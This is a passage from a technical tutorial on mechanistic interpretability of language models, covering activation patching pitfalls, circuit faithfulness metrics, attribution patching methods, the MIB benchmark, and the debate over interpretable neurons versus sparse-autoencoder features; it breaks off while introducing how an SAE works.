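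If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages are less informative than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The layer effect probably reflects mostly that one bad layer, and tracing had little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests the layer explained less of the variance (58.5% on average over all the combinations), and tracing still added at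 most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer while noise hides the subject, an artificial goal that matches the setup of tracing itself.

The results show that a fact's trace does not identify the best layer to edit. ROME successfully edits facts at layers 4–9 even when their traces peak at layers 16–20. A successful edit at a layer therefore does not show that the model stored the fact there, although such edits are commonly used to confirm a localisation.

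Tracing can still correctly show where information passes in a normal run. Hase and colleagues accept its evidence that middle MLPs matter at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. In practice, this means choosing where to edit by trying the edit at several layers. Hase and colleagues tested short English factual prompts on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

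### Patching one direction

A researcher who wants to locate a concept more precisely can patch a single direction of an activation and leave the rest alone. To patch from run A into run B along a unit vector $v$, compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $v$ by training the patch to produce a desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but does not vary between the prompts.

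Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose the first coordinate differs between the prompts but nothing later reads it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 in both runs. Let $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (-1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections on $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h_{\text{new}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, which neither prompt produces, and the output changes. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. Patching either coordinate alone would also leave the output unchanged.

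MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the names task to find two directions for the order of the two names, both at the last token. They trained one in the layer 8 MLP, which has a negligible role in the circuit, and the other in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference, where 100% would remove the preference for the right name.

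| Patched part | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that has no influence on the output. In the residual stream, the three results are similar. Every part of the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so for that column Makelov and colleagues used the part that the Name Movers' queries read. They tested on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to the training sentences does not explain the MLP direction's effect. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction does not show that the model learned to use that layer.

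The same mechanism helps explain fact-editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that a rank-one edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction of the MLP's neurons. When they removed the part of this direction that cannot affect the output, the edit scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't hold the fact.

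Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them developed. They accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion" because they regard the dormant pathway as a real property of the network. They also argue that the test in the table's second row can reject a good direction. Their example is a tiny network from Makelov et al.'s paper. It copies a number $x$ into three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$ and applies output weights (0, 2, 1), so it returns $x$. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching that unit from a run with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues kept only the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose only to 1.8.

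That loss comes from using a vector shorter than one unit. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and at that length the same direction gives the full change to 5, although a footnote in the reply states that rescaling would increase the loss. The example still exposes a weakness in the test. Because the output depends on only one direction, the deliberately misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. The whole-activation patch of the MLP in GPT-2 small is better evidence than any result from the tiny network.

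Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that on the metric Makelov and colleagues use, a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. The effect here was larger. The model's average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, enough to cut the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of five. Several heads carry the position signal, so patching one component need not flip the answer.

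Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to produce that answer. This objection does not apply to the names task, where the two groups' measurements agree. Wu and colleagues also found a successful direction in the residual stream (70% of answers changed as intended) and almost nothing in the MLP (4%). The remaining disagreement is mostly about the purpose of a patch. The MLP direction shows what the network can do when pushed into an unusual state, but it is misleading about how the network completes ordinary sentences.

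In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, because that patch involves no training. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (0, −1). If the output is the second coordinate, the two diagonals change it by 1 and −1, which add up to the whole patch's effect of 0. So when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, it is because patching the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way.

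Training that rewards larger effects selects such directions. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, the residual-stream direction's 140.7% is no better than 123.6%. Reports of a learned direction should include the whole-activation score for the same place.

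### Activations outside the normal range

Patching a whole activation can also put the model into a state that no input produces, because the patched value comes from one run and the later layers combine it with values from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions often push activations out of their natural distribution. It also mentions patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Such a departure is harmless if nothing later in the model responds to it, but it is a problem if it triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.

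*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes an automatic check. It records ordinary activations of a component, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary activations vary little. In the earlier example, (0, 1) is far from the ordinary activations because they never vary along the second coordinate. The library flags a patch when $D$ exceeds 2, then labels it probably harmless if its effect is under 10% of the original difference between the runs.

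With the formula as given, a threshold of 2 is much too low for a wide activation. A typical point from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 28 for a residual stream of width 768. A better cut-off is the 99th percentile of distances for ordinary activations not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires many more activations than dimensions. Even then, a large distance combined with a large effect is only a reason for further tests, since a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect.

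Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation to limit how much of the model the intervention disturbs. If an effect shrinks sharply under these gentler interventions, the original intervention probably created part of it.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside a claimed circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that this involves:

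| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Whole heads and MLPs; queries, keys and values; neurons; dictionary features |
| What to ablate | Components, connections between them, or longer routes |
| Replacement value | Another run's value, an average, zero, noise |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore clean values in a damaged one |
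| Target | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

No two published studies in the comparison make all the same choices when testing a circuit, and some choices make the test much easier to pass. For example, ablating components outside the circuit leaves every connection between the circuit's own heads intact, including connections the explanation does not mention. Ablating connections also removes those unmentioned ones, so it tests a more specific claim.

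The choice of baseline can also change the percentage, even if the circuit stays the same. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the isolated circuit has 2.8, dividing 2.8 by 3.5 gives a score of 80%. If the researcher instead measures recovery from corrupted prompts with a difference of −3.5, the score is (2.8 + 3.5)/7 = 90%. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation, the baseline and the raw logit differences.

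Patching results also vary randomly with the choice of replacement values. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and found that the effect differed widely from one replacement to another. If these effects have a standard deviation of 1.0 logit, the average of 15 has a standard error of 0.26, and an average effect of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1. With 100 replacements, the interval narrows to 0.4 to 0.8. Results also vary between the prompts being patched, so those need resampling too. Plotting the effect for each prompt can reveal that an average combines large positive and negative effects.

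*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how the circuit itself changes with the search method, ablation, metric, prompts and random seed. For circuits of a fixed size, the instability score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the search finds something more stable than chance. But the paper also reports that the circuits were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Being more stable than random circuits therefore does not establish that a second reasonable analysis would find the same mechanism.

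### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits can be equally faithful even when the measurement is exact. Suppose five components contribute 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −2.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 2.5. The first and fourth alone give 2.5, and so do the second and third. Both pairs are 100% faithful, but they share no components. Removing either pair from the full model leaves a logit difference of 0, so a necessity test doesn't distinguish them either.

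*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general argument for why this kind of coincidence occurs. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of components, so some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between these sums do not change the prediction. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, several faithful circuits with little overlap exist, but the proof does not show how often a search finds them in practice or whether they remain equally faithful on other prompts.

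The meaning of a circuit can be ambiguous as well. The function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and at least two formulas compute it:

$$(A \text{ or } B)\text{ and not }(A\text{ and }B), \qquad (A\text{ and not }B)\text{ or }(B\text{ and not }A)$$

The two formulas always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1 in the first formula, while both bracketed parts of the second are 0. Comparing these values with a network's activations may still not settle which formula the network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tried 56 formulas on a small network trained on XOR and found that four mapped validly onto it. It also counted 59 circuits in an example network, and individual circuits had several possible interpretations.

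Such exhaustive searches are feasible only in tiny networks, but large models also contain alternative circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has several parallel pathways that write the answer token during step-by-step reasoning. A search for the smallest faithful circuit may keep one of these pathways and discard others that the model also uses. A faithful circuit therefore supports the claim that its components are enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation, but calling it the only circuit requires evidence that the alternatives fail.

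### Checks before reporting a result

- Patch in both directions, and report the two scores separately. An average would hide a component that is necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse.
- Repeat the experiment with a second corruption, such as "Alice" in place of the second "John". If a head appears with only one corruption, limit the claim to that contrast.
- Choose components on one set of prompts and score them on another, with new names and new sentence templates. Picking the best of 144 heads and scoring it on the same prompts exaggerates its effect.
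- Compare the circuit with at least 100 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. Matching the layers matters because late heads have more direct influence on the output than early ones.
- Write down a prediction for new inputs before running them, and choose inputs for which a rival explanation predicts something else. The extra sentences about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues added are a good example.

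## Patching large models with gradient estimates and single neurons

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once takes little time, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. For a 50-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 32 × 32 × 50 = 51,200 forward passes, and patching every neuron at every position takes about 22.9 million. At a tenth of a second per pass, the heads would take almost an hour and a half and the neurons about 27 days, for one pair of prompts in one direction. Running many patches at once shortens both times, but using 100 pairs of prompts multiplies them by 100.

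Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these results from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Three passes instead of millions

Let $m(a)$ be the metric in the corrupted run, written as a function of one activation $a$. Patching changes $a$ from $a_{\text{corr}}$ to $a_{\text{clean}}$. If $m$ were a straight line, its slope at the corrupted value would be enough to predict the result:

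$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corr}}$$

The savings come from the gradient, because a single backward pass computes it for every activation in the model. The steps are:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, save the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from that metric.
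4. For each component and position, multiply the change in each number by its gradient and add up the products.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1.5) in the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimate is 2 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.9. If the logit difference changes by 6.4 between the two runs, the estimated score is 0.9/6.4 ≈ 0.14. Estimating noising instead of denoising requires running the backward pass on the clean prompt and reversing the sign of the change.

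The estimate tends to be most accurate for small parts of the model, such as one neuron or one head, because replacing a small part usually keeps later activations close to the point where the gradient was measured. Replacing the whole residual stream moves them much further. There is little need to estimate that case anyway, since patching the residual stream at 32 layers and 50 positions takes only 1,600 actual forward passes.

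### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention is a common source of bad estimates. Suppose a head can attend to "Mary" or "John", and its weight on "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the two attention scores. In the corrupted run $s = -6$, so the weight is 0.0025. Patching the head's query raises $s$ to 6 and the weight to 0.9975. But the slope at $s = -6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. If full attention to "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference, the estimated effect is 0.06 and the real one is 1.99.

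The estimate can also be too large. If $s$ starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and rises to 6, the estimated change is 1.5, which is impossible because the weight cannot exceed 1. The true change is 0.50.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a repaired version of the method, AtP\*, in 2024. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly, without rerunning the whole model, and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the first example, the weight changes by 0.995, which the gradient converts into 1.99 logits.

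AtP\* also deals with cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through a later layer, for a real effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimates the second effect at −2.0, the total estimate is 0 and the head is missed. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one of five such passes blocks the opposing route and gives 2.0 while the other four give 0, the average is 0.4. This is large enough to put the head on a shortlist, though it no longer estimates the head's effect because the sign is lost. A 32-layer model needs 32 backward passes instead of one.

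Integrated gradients is a more general repair. Instead of using the slope at one end, it averages the slopes at $n$ points between the corrupted and clean values:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\,a_{\text{corr}} + \frac{i}{n}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})}$$

For the attention weight that rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, the methods compare as follows.

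| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Slope at the corrupted value | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, 2 points | 1.51 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 0.994 |
| Recomputed attention weights | 0.995 |
| Real patch | 0.995 |

Integrated gradients on a single activation adds up the slope along a path, so with enough points it gives the exact effect of patching that activation. Doing this separately for every activation would take more compute than patching, so practical versions move many activations together. Each score is then one activation's share of the group's joint effect.

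Researchers disagree about what to move along the path. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish moving the internal activations directly from moving the prompt's embeddings and letting the activations change as a result. The second version multiplies the output's average slope with respect to a neuron by the neuron's total change, which can be inaccurate if the neuron changes at an uneven rate. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 2, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The neuron contributes 2, but the method multiplies the average slope of 1 by the total change of 1 and gives 1.

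### Scoring connections

Gradients can also estimate path patching. The residual stream is a sum, so if the output of component $u$ changes only on its way to a later component $v$, the input of $v$ changes by the same amount. Edge attribution patching multiplies that change by the metric's gradient at the input of $v$:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corr}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\mathrm{input}_v}$$

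In the earlier example, the head's output changed by (2, −0.5). If the gradient at the input of one later head is (0.3, 0), the connection between the two heads scores 0.6, two thirds of the first head's score of 0.9. By the chain rule, the scores of all the connections out of a component, including the one to the final output, add up to the component's own score.

The older alternative is ACDC, an automated search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It starts with every connection in place and works backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's value with the corrupted one, and permanently deletes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold. On the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. ACDC needs a forward pass for each connection it tests, and its result can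 depend on the order of the tests. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. Syed, Rager and Conmy later found that edge attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, with far fewer passes.

### Confirming a shortlist

The usual advice is to rank components by their estimated effects, then patch the top candidates to measure their actual effects. Patching 100 components on 20 pairs of prompts takes 2,000 passes, or a few minutes at the speed assumed above. It helps to plot the estimated effects against the measured ones. If they agree for these 100 components, the ranking is probably reliable for similar components further down. If they disagree, integrated gradients is worth the extra passes.

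This catches components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but not those it misses, because they never reach the shortlist. One way to look for missed components is to split the low-scoring ones into random groups and patch each group at once. If a group has a large effect, it contains something important, and repeatedly splitting it in half will locate the cause. A small effect is weaker evidence, since a helpful and a harmful head in the same group can cancel out, so the groups should be reshuffled at least once. Kramár and colleagues used the same idea to derive a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

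### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. It fixes the ablation, baseline and prompts so that faithfulness scores are comparable between search methods. The tasks include the names task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

One half of the benchmark is about finding circuits. A method ranks the components or connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. It computes the faithfulness of each circuit $C$:

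$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with everything ablated. If these are 3.5 and 0.5, a circuit that reaches 3.2 has a faithfulness of 2.7/3.0 = 0.9. One summary score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so it favours methods whose small circuits already do the task well. The other is the distance between that curve and 1, which favours circuits that behave like the full model. In GPT-2 small, a circuit without the Negative Name Movers can have a larger logit difference than the model itself. That improves the first score but worsens the second.

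Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask did best on this half. A mask gives each connection a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these numbers to preserve the behaviour while switching off as many connections as possible. Entrants in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 improved on the first results, partly by combining the scores of several methods.

The other half of the benchmark tests where a model stores a named intermediate value. For instance, a model answering a multiple-choice question may first work out the position of the right option and then look up its letter. To test whether certain features hold the position, the benchmark patches in only those features' values from a prompt where the right option is in a different position. The features pass if the model then gives the letter at the new position.

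Distributed alignment search did best in this comparison, and SAE features did no better than "neurons". Here "neurons" means the plain dimensions of a hidden vector, such as the residual stream, not the neurons inside an MLP. The result is therefore evidence against using SAEs for this purpose, but it provides little evidence about MLP neurons. Distributed alignment search also had an advantage because it fits its directions to the value being tested, while a method that uses an SAE can only choose among fixed features.

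### Neurons against SAE features

Estimating 22.9 million neuron effects is worthwhile only if neurons are useful units. Many researchers have assumed they are not, since a model in superposition would spread each feature over many neurons. Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair to neurons in two ways.

Earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with MLP outputs rather than with the neurons inside the MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and an output of 4,096 numbers. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to become meaningful during training. Nothing comparable singles out the individual numbers in the output.

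Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject–verb agreement. The model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and harder versions put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four templates and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, the same fraction after ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

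The second problem was the attribution method. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which changes the backward pass so that every step behaves as if it were linear:

- It treats the scale of each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats the attention weights as constants.
- It replaces the slope of the nonlinear function SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, with the ratio of its output to its input.
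- Where the model multiplies two activations, it halves the gradient.

SiLU shows why this can help. For an input of −3 it returns −0.14. Multiplying the input by the slope there, −0.088, gives +0.26, which is too large and has the wrong sign. RelP instead multiplies the input by the ratio of output to input, 0.047, and gets −0.14. The halving corrects a different error. A neuron in Llama 3 is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through SiLU. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each number, for the correct total of 6.

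RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. Using RelP, they found a circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons that was nearly perfectly faithful and complete, matching circuits of SAE features from MLP outputs. They found further support in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and report that RelP is also the best attribution method on MIB.

Some details of the comparison favoured the SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and a circuit could include the entire reconstruction error as a single unit. Neurons have no reconstruction error because their values come directly from the model.

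The 200 neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism, though. Each test ablated one kind of unit, so the attention heads kept running while Arora and colleagues ablated the other neurons. Grammatical number is also a simple property with a one-word answer. And the experiment measured how few neurons are enough, not whether a person can understand them.

RelP's second rule also treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient passes through queries and keys. RelP therefore misses the effect a head has by changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work. Tasks that depend on such heads also require AtP\* or real patching of the queries.

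### From neurons to connections

A list of neurons is not an explanation by itself, so Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between them. They kept the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which allows up to 500,000 connections, and compared two versions of RelP. One blocks the gradient at the MLPs in between, so each score covers only the direct effect of one neuron on another. The other includes effects that pass through further neurons. The blocking version did better, reaching more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. They report this as 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% of 500,000. A diagram with 100,000 connections is too large for a person to read, even when it explains a sentence of only two words.

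The method can also work without a corrupted prompt. It then treats the corrupted value of each activation as zero, so the change in an activation is its full value. Circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than those made of the other units, and RelP again beat integrated gradients. Using zero as the baseline helps with behaviours that have no natural partner prompt, but the results are less specific. For example, a neuron that prepares the model for any verb cancels out when "The parent" is the partner prompt, but it can rank near the top when the baseline is zero.

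### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether such circuits are readable by tracing how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had studied the same kind of question using attribution graphs built on trained features, and had found separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin.

Arora and colleagues used no partner prompt. As the metric they took the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and were left with 257. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

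| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various Texas locations |
| Texas | 2 | (none listed) |
| Say a capital | 4 | The phrase "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups, all except State, and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

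The match with Anthropic's groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Arora and colleagues, who call it striking, knew which groups to expect and chose 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions. The description of one of the two Dallas neurons is mainly about Houston. They also chose the factor for each group separately, on a single question.

A follow-up test used all 50 questions, which left less room for picking examples. It multiplied the activation of the most important neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the model's first answer from the capital to the state. A researcher who found this neuron by attribution alone could test a specific causal claim on new questions without training anything.

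The descriptions did require preparation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already had automatically generated ones from a 2024 project that two of the paper's authors worked on. In that project, a language model wrote 20 candidates per neuron, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. A new model has no such descriptions, but only the neurons in the circuit need them. A researcher can run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, save the passages that most activate each of those few hundred neurons, and have a language model write descriptions from those passages.

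### How many neurons have one job?

Descriptions like these are useful only if a short description can capture what a neuron does. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is true of most neurons. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

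A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. A neuron's activation in such a model is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts the two sides separately, so the figure for whole neurons would be lower. If the poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, though the two jobs could differ.

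Cammarata helped to make the opposite case in 2020, when he co-wrote a paper that presented a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, as a mixture of cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. He explains many apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to others during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

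The 90% comes from audits that Cammarata calls preliminary. He warns that the number depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the judge still considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

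Weak activations can make a large difference. Suppose that in every thousand tokens, a neuron has the value 10 on one token, always about the Titanic, and 0.5 on 200 others about various subjects. The Titanic tokens account for 9% of the neuron's total activation, but 67% if the values are squared first. Whether "Titanic" is a good label depends on which measure a researcher cares about. In a patching experiment on a sentence about steam engines, only the weak activations matter.

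A comparison over time has the same problem. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as interpretable. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, these were the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance in activation. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But predicting half of the variance is a much harder test than having one main meaning, so the two figures do not show how much of the rise is due to better tools. The blog thezvi makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen.

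Someone who looks for a common theme in a set of examples will often find one. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author is sympathetic to Cammarata, gives the example of an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. To test whether such a theme is a discovery or just a clever label, one would have to use it to predict what else activates the neuron. Cammarata describes one case that comes close to such a test. A neuron that fired mostly on "pr" also fired on strings of apparently random characters, which turned out to contain "pr" words when he decoded them.

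Other interpretability researchers were less impressed than much of the public. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

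Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may act differently in combination. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to SAE features. Someone who has to explain one behaviour more immediately needs to know whether a neuron's description predicts its activations on new text.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses that question more directly and concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It evaluates descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activations and constructing inputs for it, and uses random directions as a baseline. The baseline matters because a judge who finds a theme in most neurons might find one in most random directions too. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so a replication by another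 group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

One of their examples is a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes. Cammarata might call the tornado response an offshoot, while Nanda might call it a second meaning. A researcher tracing a sentence about the weather needs a description of the neuron that mentions both.

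## What a trained dictionary adds and what it costs

Ideally, a dictionary has one feature for Colorado and another for tornadoes, even if the model uses the same neuron for both. Learning such features takes a second training run on hundreds of millions of activations or more.

### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network that learns from activations recorded at one place in the model, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For an activation $x$ it computes

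$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a sparse code $f(x)$, which has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds them up to rebuild $x$.

The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, with a separate threshold for each feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use JumpReLU in a large collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its basic training loss is

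$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every active feature. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation and none would need a clear meaning.

A two-dimensional example shows what the SAE can lose. Let features A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120° apart. The encoder uses the same three directions, and the threshold is 0.5.

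| True content | Activation | Encoder output before the threshold | Sparse code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
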